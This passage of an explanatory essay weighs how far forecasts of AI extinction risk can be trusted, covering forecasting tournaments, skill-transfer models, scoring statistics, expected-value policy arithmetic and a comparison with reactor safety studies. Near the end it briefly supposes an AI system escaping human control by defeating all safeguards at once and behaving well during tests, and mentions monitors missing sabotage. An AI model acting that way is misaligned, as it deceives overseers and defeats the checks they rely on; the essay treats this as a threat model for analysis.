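A weight of 2% gives an estimate of about 2.1%, and a weight of 19% gives about 12%. These are close to the median estimates for 2100 that superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave in the 2022 tournament. The match is a coincidence, since the counts are invented, but the example shows how two careful people could agree on all the historical data and still differ by a factor of six. They would be disagreeing about how much AI resembles a species, and a forecasting record in geopolitics or on AI benchmarks is weak evidence of how well someone judges that.

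The class of failed predictions has another problem, at least for extinction. If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to record it. If many planets like Earth each faced ten dangers, each with a 1% chance of ending all intelligent life there, intelligent life would survive on about 90% of them. If each danger had a 50% chance, it would survive on about 0.1%. In both cases, the survivors would have the same record of ten failed predictions of extinction.

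How much this matters is disputable. A prisoner facing a firing squad can only ever observe surviving it, but one who survives has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. By the same logic, humanity's survival may be some evidence that past dangers were small. The reply also doesn't apply to records of lesser disasters. The death of a tenth of humanity would leave about seven billion witnesses, so the long list of catastrophes that didn't happen is still some evidence.

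No one would be left to observe human extinction, so the forecasts people care about most will resolve only when it is too late to use the answer. Sempere adds that some people who expect AI to turn on humanity without warning have few short-term views they are willing to bet on. They may be right, but they can't build a track record that supports their view before the event.

### People who were right about AI's capabilities

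People often dismiss superforecasters because they think a track record counts only in the exact field where someone earned it. Applied strictly, that rule also limits how much weight to give people who foresaw the progress of AI. They have been right about what AI systems can do, but the risk also depends on how governments, companies and the public respond.

Nardo (2026), who belongs to the community that takes AI risk most seriously, makes this point in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. ("Alpha" is investors' slang for an edge over the market.) Nardo thinks the community's forecasters earned their reputation by taking steady trends in AI seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. The main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of the years to 2026.

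| | Technical predictions | Political and cultural predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Text predictors turn into chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then act as agents | |
| | By 2023, revenue can repay training runs that cost over $100 million | |
| | The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | |
| **Wrong** | | The internet splits into separate ideological versions, such as a Christian one |
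| | | AI-driven censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles |
| | | AI persuasion shifts people's political views |

The contrast is striking, but the list is a summary by someone arguing for a thesis. It leaves out how hard each prediction was, and political predictions five years ahead are hard for everybody. Showing that the skill failed to carry over would require comparing Kokotajlo's political forecasts with other people's forecasts on the same questions.

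Nardo argues more broadly that politics, the economy and culture will now shape how AI goes more than technical trends do. Nobody can predict by extending a trend line whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, how the public will react to a near-disaster, or whether lost jobs will set off a populist backlash, and against whom. If Nardo is right, a good record of forecasting AI capabilities will matter less in the next few years than it did in the last few, and experience of forecasting politics will matter more.

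Nardo sees some support for this in the fact that forecasts have become less precise. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario alone in a weekend and committed to one picture of the world five years ahead. *AI 2027* took a team several months, looked only about two years ahead, and gave wide ranges for its dates. A simpler explanation is that the later team was more honest about its uncertainty. A single confident picture isn't better forecasting just because much of it came true.

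Nardo also credits the same people with predicting misalignment by conceptual reasoning. These predictions would be the most valuable part of their record, since misalignment is more directly related to catastrophe than any benchmark result. But the post lists no dated ones that a reader could score, so it is hard to know how much credit they deserve.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a set of three beliefs: that AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams says that people who hold these beliefs seem to have a better forecasting record on capabilities than many of their critics, but thinks AI will improve itself more slowly than they expect and transform society more gradually.

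Separating direction from speed and scale is useful, because a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the others. But the distinction only partly helps the sceptic. The critics' errors on benchmarks were mostly about speed, so the enthusiasts have the better record there on speed as well as direction. Williams has a stronger case about the world outside the laboratory, where most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or GDP so far.

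Williams also appeals to the principle that crazy things rarely happen, which is close to the reasoning Kokotajlo wanted people to stop calling an outside view. The principle is a reasonable starting point, but anyone relying on it would have given very low odds to AI solving two Millennium Problems in 2026. Williams admits that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive and thinks the chance that the enthusiasts are right should weigh heavily in public decisions. Even if the enthusiasts are right about all three beliefs, a catastrophe may not follow, because none of the three is a claim that AI will do harm.

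### How much a record in one field is worth in another

A simple model shows what is at stake in all this. Measure people's skill in two fields in standard deviations above or below the average, and let r be the correlation between the two. Then

expected skill in the new field = r × skill in the old field

The table shows how well a superforecaster who is two standard deviations above average in geopolitics (roughly the top 2%) would be expected to forecast AI risk, for two values of r. It assumes that skill in both fields follows a bell curve.

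| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected skill on AI risk, in standard deviations | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Share of people below that level | 84% | 58% |
| Chance that this person is worse than average on AI risk | 12% | 42% |

If the correlation between skill at forecasting geopolitics and skill at forecasting AI risk is 0.5, a superforecaster's geopolitical record is substantial evidence of skill on AI risk. If the correlation is 0.1, the record is a slight reason to prefer the superforecaster to a random person, and almost any other information about the two would outweigh it. Luck weakens the inference further. If half of the variation in geopolitical scores is luck, someone whose score is two standard deviations above average has an expected geopolitical skill 2 × √0.5, or about 1.4, standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.5, their expected skill on AI risk is about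 0.7 standard deviations above average.

The model also applies to people with a record of forecasting AI capabilities. Suppose skill on AI risk has a correlation (r) of 0.1 with skill in geopolitics and 0.3 with skill on AI capabilities. A superforecaster two standard deviations above average in geopolitics would then have an expected skill of 0.2 on AI risk, while a capability forecaster only one standard deviation above average would have 0.3, so the less impressive record would be the better guide. If the correlations were reversed, the superforecaster would be ahead by 0.6 to 0.1.

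Nobody knows either correlation for AI catastrophe. Measuring one would require accuracy scores on both subjects, but the near-zero correlations from the 2022 tournament were between accuracy and opinions about risk. The correlation could even be negative. If superforecasters succeed partly because they expect little change, as Sempere fears, that habit might make them worse than average in a fast-changing field. Skill in this model is also only relative, so if nobody can forecast AI catastrophe, the forecasts of someone one standard deviation above average are still of no use.

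Researchers can at least measure how skill carries over between fields where outcomes are known. LEAP could do this for politics and AI capabilities if the same people answered enough questions on both. AI forecasters make this easier because they can answer thousands of questions of every kind, and Alexander thinks the main task now is to find out how their accuracy falls as questions become less ordinary. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on questions about cause and effect using Freeciv, a strategy game about the rise of civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, then compare the forecasts with how often each outcome occurs. But the game has fixed rules, and a system that forecasts it well might still do badly where the rules are unknown.

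## Does the lack of a direct record justify ignoring risk forecasts?

Nobody knows how much skill in other fields carries over to forecasting AI catastrophe. One response is to give the forecasts less weight, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should give them no weight. They make an exception for forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores and effects on the economy, because someone who has predicted several of these well is likely to predict the next ones well.

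### Why Narayanan and Kapoor would ignore the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rules out counting past cases, because AI has no agreed reference class, and considers whether anyone could deduce the probability from a trusted theory instead. In one Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Similarly, asteroid researchers can use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin the world's harvests.

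AI has no such theory. The closest attempts are based on the very uncertain assumption that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that were true, it would not help predict whether people could control that AI.

That leaves personal judgment as the basis for a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might seek resources in space and leave the Earth alone. They conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge, which is fair except on AI's abilities. The AI experts gave the benchmark results that AI achieved over the next few years two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

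Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People often become AI researchers because they already believe AI will change the world, and among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can be a sign of commitment to the cause. The tournament's experts did have unusually strong links to effective altruism. But forecasters may also have reasons to guess too low, such as a habit of expecting little change. Narayanan and Kapoor find these reasons less persuasive and set them aside, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict what others may do. That political position has no bearing on how large the risk is.

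Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and object only to using the estimates of existential risk from AI in policy. Some replies to them miss this point. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that people revise as evidence comes in, and so doesn't require a series of repeated cases. Alexander defends much the same view of probability in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, where his examples include a landing on Mars before 2050.

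Their essay is weaker where it describes restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked in a comment how anyone can be confident about which policies raise that risk if nobody can estimate it.

### Averages, attention and mainframes

Shendruk and Harford wrote for a general audience in September and October 2026, after Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% had spread widely. Shendruk calls such figures hunches with a percent sign and argues that combining many of them only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number".

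Taking the median of the forecasts clearly improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament, but it can't remove a mistake that most forecasters share. On AI risk, no outcome will reveal such a mistake in time.

Shendruk also worries that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists more than 1,600 incidents. In one, fraudsters used fake videos of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Surveys could test whether fear of extinction makes people care less about such cases. Even if it does, that wouldn't show that the extinction forecasts are wrong.

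Harford asks what the forecasts are for. Many predictions are small talk or bids for attention. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, built a reputation by advertising the forecasts that had come true. Even an accurate forecast can be useless. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but forgot to ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles.

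This objection would apply even if forecasters of AI risk had a perfect record. A government that knew the risk was 3% would still not know whether to spend its money on securing laboratories, defending power grids or negotiating with China. That is a reason to ask forecasters for more than a number, while still taking the number into account.

### How many questions it takes to tell 3% from 0.38%

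The strongest argument for ignoring the forecasts is that scores can hardly distinguish between them. Suppose two forecasters face a series of unrelated dangers. One gives each danger a 3% chance of striking, which is the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100. The other gives each a 0.38% chance, the superforecasters' median. If a danger strikes, the first forecaster gave that outcome about 7.9 times the probability that the second did (3 / 0.38). If it doesn't, the second gave that outcome about 1.03 times the probability that the first did (0.9962 / 0.97).

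The ratios multiply from question to question, so it is easier to add up their logarithms. If p is the true chance, each question moves the total towards the higher forecast by an average of

p × ln(0.03 / 0.0038) + (1 − p) × ln(0.97 / 0.9962)

This comes to 0.0361 if 3% is right and −0.0187 if 0.38% is right, where the minus sign means that the total moves towards the lower forecast. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a total of ln 20, or about 3. The number of questions needed is therefore

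ln 20 / 0.0361 ≈ 83 if 3% is right

ln 20 / 0.0187 ≈ 160 if 0.38% is right

These are averages, and actual results depend heavily on luck because so few of the dangers occur. The table shows possible results over 83 questions if the true chance is 3% on each.

| Dangers that strike | Chance of this | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9 to 1 for the wrong forecast |
| One | 20% | About even |
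| Two | 26% | 7 to 1 for the right forecast |
| Three or more | 46% | At least 58 to 1 for the right forecast |

So even after 83 questions, the better forecaster has slightly less than an even chance of a 20 to 1 lead. Extinction from AI by 2100 is a single question, and if humanity survives, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.03, which is almost no evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the problem look far worse. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the other forecaster gets the better score.

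But in their example the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the noise comes from one of them getting an easier or luckier set. If they answer the same questions, as they would in a tournament, they differ only where the true chance is below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough to tell them apart under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would be on rare events. That is still too many for a person, but an AI forecaster could answer them all. The eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3% is much wider than the gap in their example, which is why 83 or 160 questions can be enough.

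Even so, skill at forecasting ordinary rare events might not carry over to AI catastrophe. Reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting each other's answers, doesn't solve that problem. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it may work less well from now on, because forecasters can simply copy the tournament's published medians. Cruxes that resolve by 2030 could show much sooner which of the two camps forecasts better, though mostly on what AI can do.

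### Assuming no risk is also a forecast

A government that discards every risk estimate still has to decide which precautions to pay for. Narayanan and Kapoor advise it to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. A government that followed this rule strictly would make the same choices as one that had forecast a risk of zero. Nobody has a track record for that forecast either, and for the reasons just given, a century of survival would be weak evidence for it.

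The choice matters because so many lives are at stake. The expected number of lives that a precaution saves is

population × risk of extinction × share of the risk that the precaution removes

In a population of 8 billion, a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk would save an expected 3 million lives or so at the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, and 24 million at the experts' 3%. On either forecast, the precaution looks far more valuable than most things governments do. It would be worthless if the risk were zero, so in this example replacing the experts' figure with the superforecasters' changes the decision much less than replacing the superforecasters' figure with zero.

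The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons similarly in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he explains why he joined the advisory panel of Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and set up the institute for other mathematicians who want to do the same. Gowers isn't an expert and doesn't know how worried he should be, but he writes that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

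His figure is right if he means that mathematicians would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but that is a large effect. It would remove a thirtieth of the risk if the risk is 3%, and more than a quarter if it is 0.38%. If he means that they would remove a thousandth of the existing risk, the expected number of lives saved would be 240,000 at a 3% risk or 30,000 at 0.38%. The choice between these two readings changes the answer more than the choice between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts does.

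*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that urgent research and precautions are warranted if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. The 1% is the chance of building the technology, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still accept the conclusion. The essay leaves open which precautions to take, and most of the disagreement is about that.

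### Objections to multiplying small risks by large numbers

The most serious objection is that this arithmetic can justify almost anything. American regulators are willing to impose costs of roughly $10 million to prevent one death. At that rate, removing a tenth of a 0.38% risk would be worth about $30 trillion, or about a year of US output. For a 3% risk, the same proportional cut would be worth $240 trillion, about twice the world's yearly output. Counting people who might live in later centuries makes the figure larger still. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. Sarma and colleagues warn in their RAND report that people can defend every additional safety measure by pointing to some unlikely catastrophe.

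The least well-supported number in the calculation is usually how much the precaution would reduce the risk. Forecasters have argued for years about whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%, but the "tenth" in the example above is an assumption. A real precaution might remove a tenth of the risk, remove none of it, or increase it by driving research into secrecy.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained that this is especially hard to estimate for AI because there is no baseline in which nobody tries to reduce the risk. Researchers can calculate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them, then calculate how much a deflection mission would help. For climate change, they can work out what happens if nobody cuts emissions. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a product people want to buy, so an estimate of the risk already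 includes a guess about how hard they will try.

Money spent on AI risk also can't be spent on anything else, and the alternatives may have speculative benefits too. Suppose a pandemic programme would cut the risk of a pandemic over the next ten years by a tenth. Samotsvety puts that risk at 22%, so if an average pandemic killed 10 million people, the programme would save 220,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than the AI programme's 3 million. But the pandemic estimate is based on a century of records, and public health officials know roughly what vaccines and surveillance achieve. If the AI programme had only a one in 20 chance of working, it would save 150,000 lives in expectation, and the pandemic programme would be the better choice.

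So the useful comparison is with what the same money could do elsewhere. If a government could save a life in some other way for $100,000, a measure against AI risk is worth its cost only when the risk is above

cost / (share of the risk removed × population × $100,000)

The table applies this to two invented measures.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
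| Testing AI systems before release | $1 billion | 1% | 0.0125% |
| Halting the development of advanced AI | $10 trillion | 50% | 2.5% |

The testing programme passes on both the superforecasters' figure and the experts', while the halt passes only on the experts'. A government could therefore pay for the tests without settling the dispute over the risk, but it would have to address that dispute when deciding on the halt. A better track record would be most useful for decisions like the halt.

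### What people hear when someone says "10%"

A different complaint is that quoting a number gives it authority. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, thinks charts and simulations create an "illusory objectivity". He recalls the computer models of the 1970s that added numbers to earlier warnings that the world would run out of food. Those warnings were badly wrong, but a single failed prediction chosen for being famous can't show how often such warnings fail.

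People also interpret the same figure very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic. Details also get lost in reporting, as when Shendruk gives Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030". At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance over ten years means about a 4% chance over the first four.

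But leaving out the number doesn't solve the problem. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A reader could take that to mean 1% or 40%. The phrase has as much of Christiano's authority behind it as a percentage would, and later events could never show that it was too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about Khan makes sense only because she had given a figure. Readers can also infer something about Narayanan and Kapoor's own estimate from it, since a thousandth of 15% is 0.015%.

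Forecasters should publish their reasoning and its limits along with their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask for this and praise the 2022 tournament for doing it. They have much less respect for surveys that report only the average of many researchers' guesses.

### Ranges, safe bets and triggers

There are several ways to use forecasts without trusting any one of them, and the simplest is to give a range. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. That range is much more informative than their median of 3%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but prefers to show the whole distribution because "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

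The expected number of deaths depends on the average of the forecasts, which a range can't replace. Suppose a government trusts ten advisers equally, and nine put the risk at 0.1% while one puts it at 30%. The median is 0.1%, but the average is about 3.1%. A government whose advisers all said 3.1% would face the same expected loss, but the one with divided advisers has much more to gain from finding out who is right, so it should spend more on research and be readier to change course.

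Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* proposes keeping the parts of a forecast that people can check and dropping the overall probability. During COVID-19, hospitals could count the patients who needed beds, and these counts were useful well before anyone knew what share of infected people would die. For AI, researchers can measure how often existing safety methods fail or test when a model deceives its users. Combining such findings into a 15% chance of extinction requires judgments about things that have never happened. This description is reasonable, but decisions about the largest and most expensive measures depend on the overall probability, so somebody will have to make those judgments anyway.

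Governments could also look for measures that are worthwhile on any plausible forecast. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a September 2026 essay that society shouldn't rely only on alignment, which means making AI systems' goals match people's. They would add monitoring and human oversight in case alignment fails, AI tools that detect and stop AI attacks, and plans for restoring infrastructure afterwards. The last two would also help against human hackers, so a government could justify them even if it thought AI would never act against anyone. They would do much less against an engineered virus, however. Governments that favour measures justified on every forecast will also tend to pick cheap ones, which may not be enough if the experts who give high odds are right.

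Sarma and colleagues want governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and takes years to prepare for. The report is about when human-level AI will arrive, but its advice applies easily to extinction risk too. The advice also addresses Harford's complaint about the mainframe company, since a scenario has to describe what happens, not just how much of it.

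Each kind of policy would then depend on its own evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, provided the government has already built the means to deliver it. Research funding and technical expertise are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, so they shouldn't depend on a predicted date.

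Governments should also decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single result led to a dramatic change in policy. People also argue about what a threshold means once AI reaches it. For example, OpenAI's figure of 46% for research tasks of two to four hours measures success only on the tasks that people handed over, and they may have kept the hardest work for themselves. It therefore doesn't show that AI can do nearly half of AI research.

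If a trigger only prompts a review, officials can hold the review and do nothing. Preparing too much also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that only large companies can afford to follow and research that nobody starts because of those rules. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that never happened. Under the shortest timelines, many of the preparations that Sarma and colleagues recommend would come too late.

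### Reactor accidents

Governments have acted on forecasts of unprecedented disasters before. When the United States began licensing commercial nuclear power stations, no such station had ever melted down. Engineers couldn't count meltdowns, but they could count the failures of pumps, valves and generators, and then work out which combinations would cause one. Suppose that a meltdown requires the main pump to fail, the backup pump to fail as well, and the operators to miss the problem. If the chances are 1 in 100 a year for the main pump, 1 in 100 for the backup and 1 in 10 for the operators, the risk is

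1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 per year

This estimate holds only if the main pump and the backup fail independently. If a tenth of the main pump's failures come from floods or fires that also knock out the backup, the risk rises to about 1 in 9,000. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled both the normal cooling and most of the emergency generators.

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, used this method to estimate the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Since then, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima have destroyed the cores of five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because the study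 covered only two American designs, but the estimate was probably too low.

The study was still useful because it had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. A risk estimate made without a direct record can be wrong by a factor of five and still show where the weak points are.

Carlsmith's six steps to an AI catastrophe resemble the engineers' calculation, but his probabilities are all judgments, while theirs came partly from maintenance records. Researchers could replace some of his judgments with counts. They can already measure, for example, how often a monitoring system misses an AI model's sabotage attempt in a test. But such counts go out of date quickly because companies release new models every few months, whereas a type of pump may stay in service for decades.

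Assuming that safeguards fail independently is an even bigger problem. Pumps sometimes fail together by accident, but an AI system that was trying to escape human control would have a reason to defeat every safeguard at once, and to behave well in the tests that produced the failure rates. Multiplying those rates would then give a risk estimate that was far too low. Engineers can also list most of the ways a reactor could melt down, because the design is fixed and they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable list for AI. After each nuclear accident, regulators could correct their estimates and change the rules for hundreds of other reactors, which they couldn't do after human extinction.

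The law also requires a company to convince the regulator that a reactor is safe enough before loading any fuel, so if nobody can estimate the risk, the reactor stays off. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the government instead, out of concern for people's freedom. But a large part of the case for licensing reactors is that the people living nearby never agreed to the danger, and this applies to AI too, since nobody can move away from an AI catastrophe. Someone persuaded by this can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the unreliability of the forecasts and still conclude that AI companies should have to show their systems are safe.
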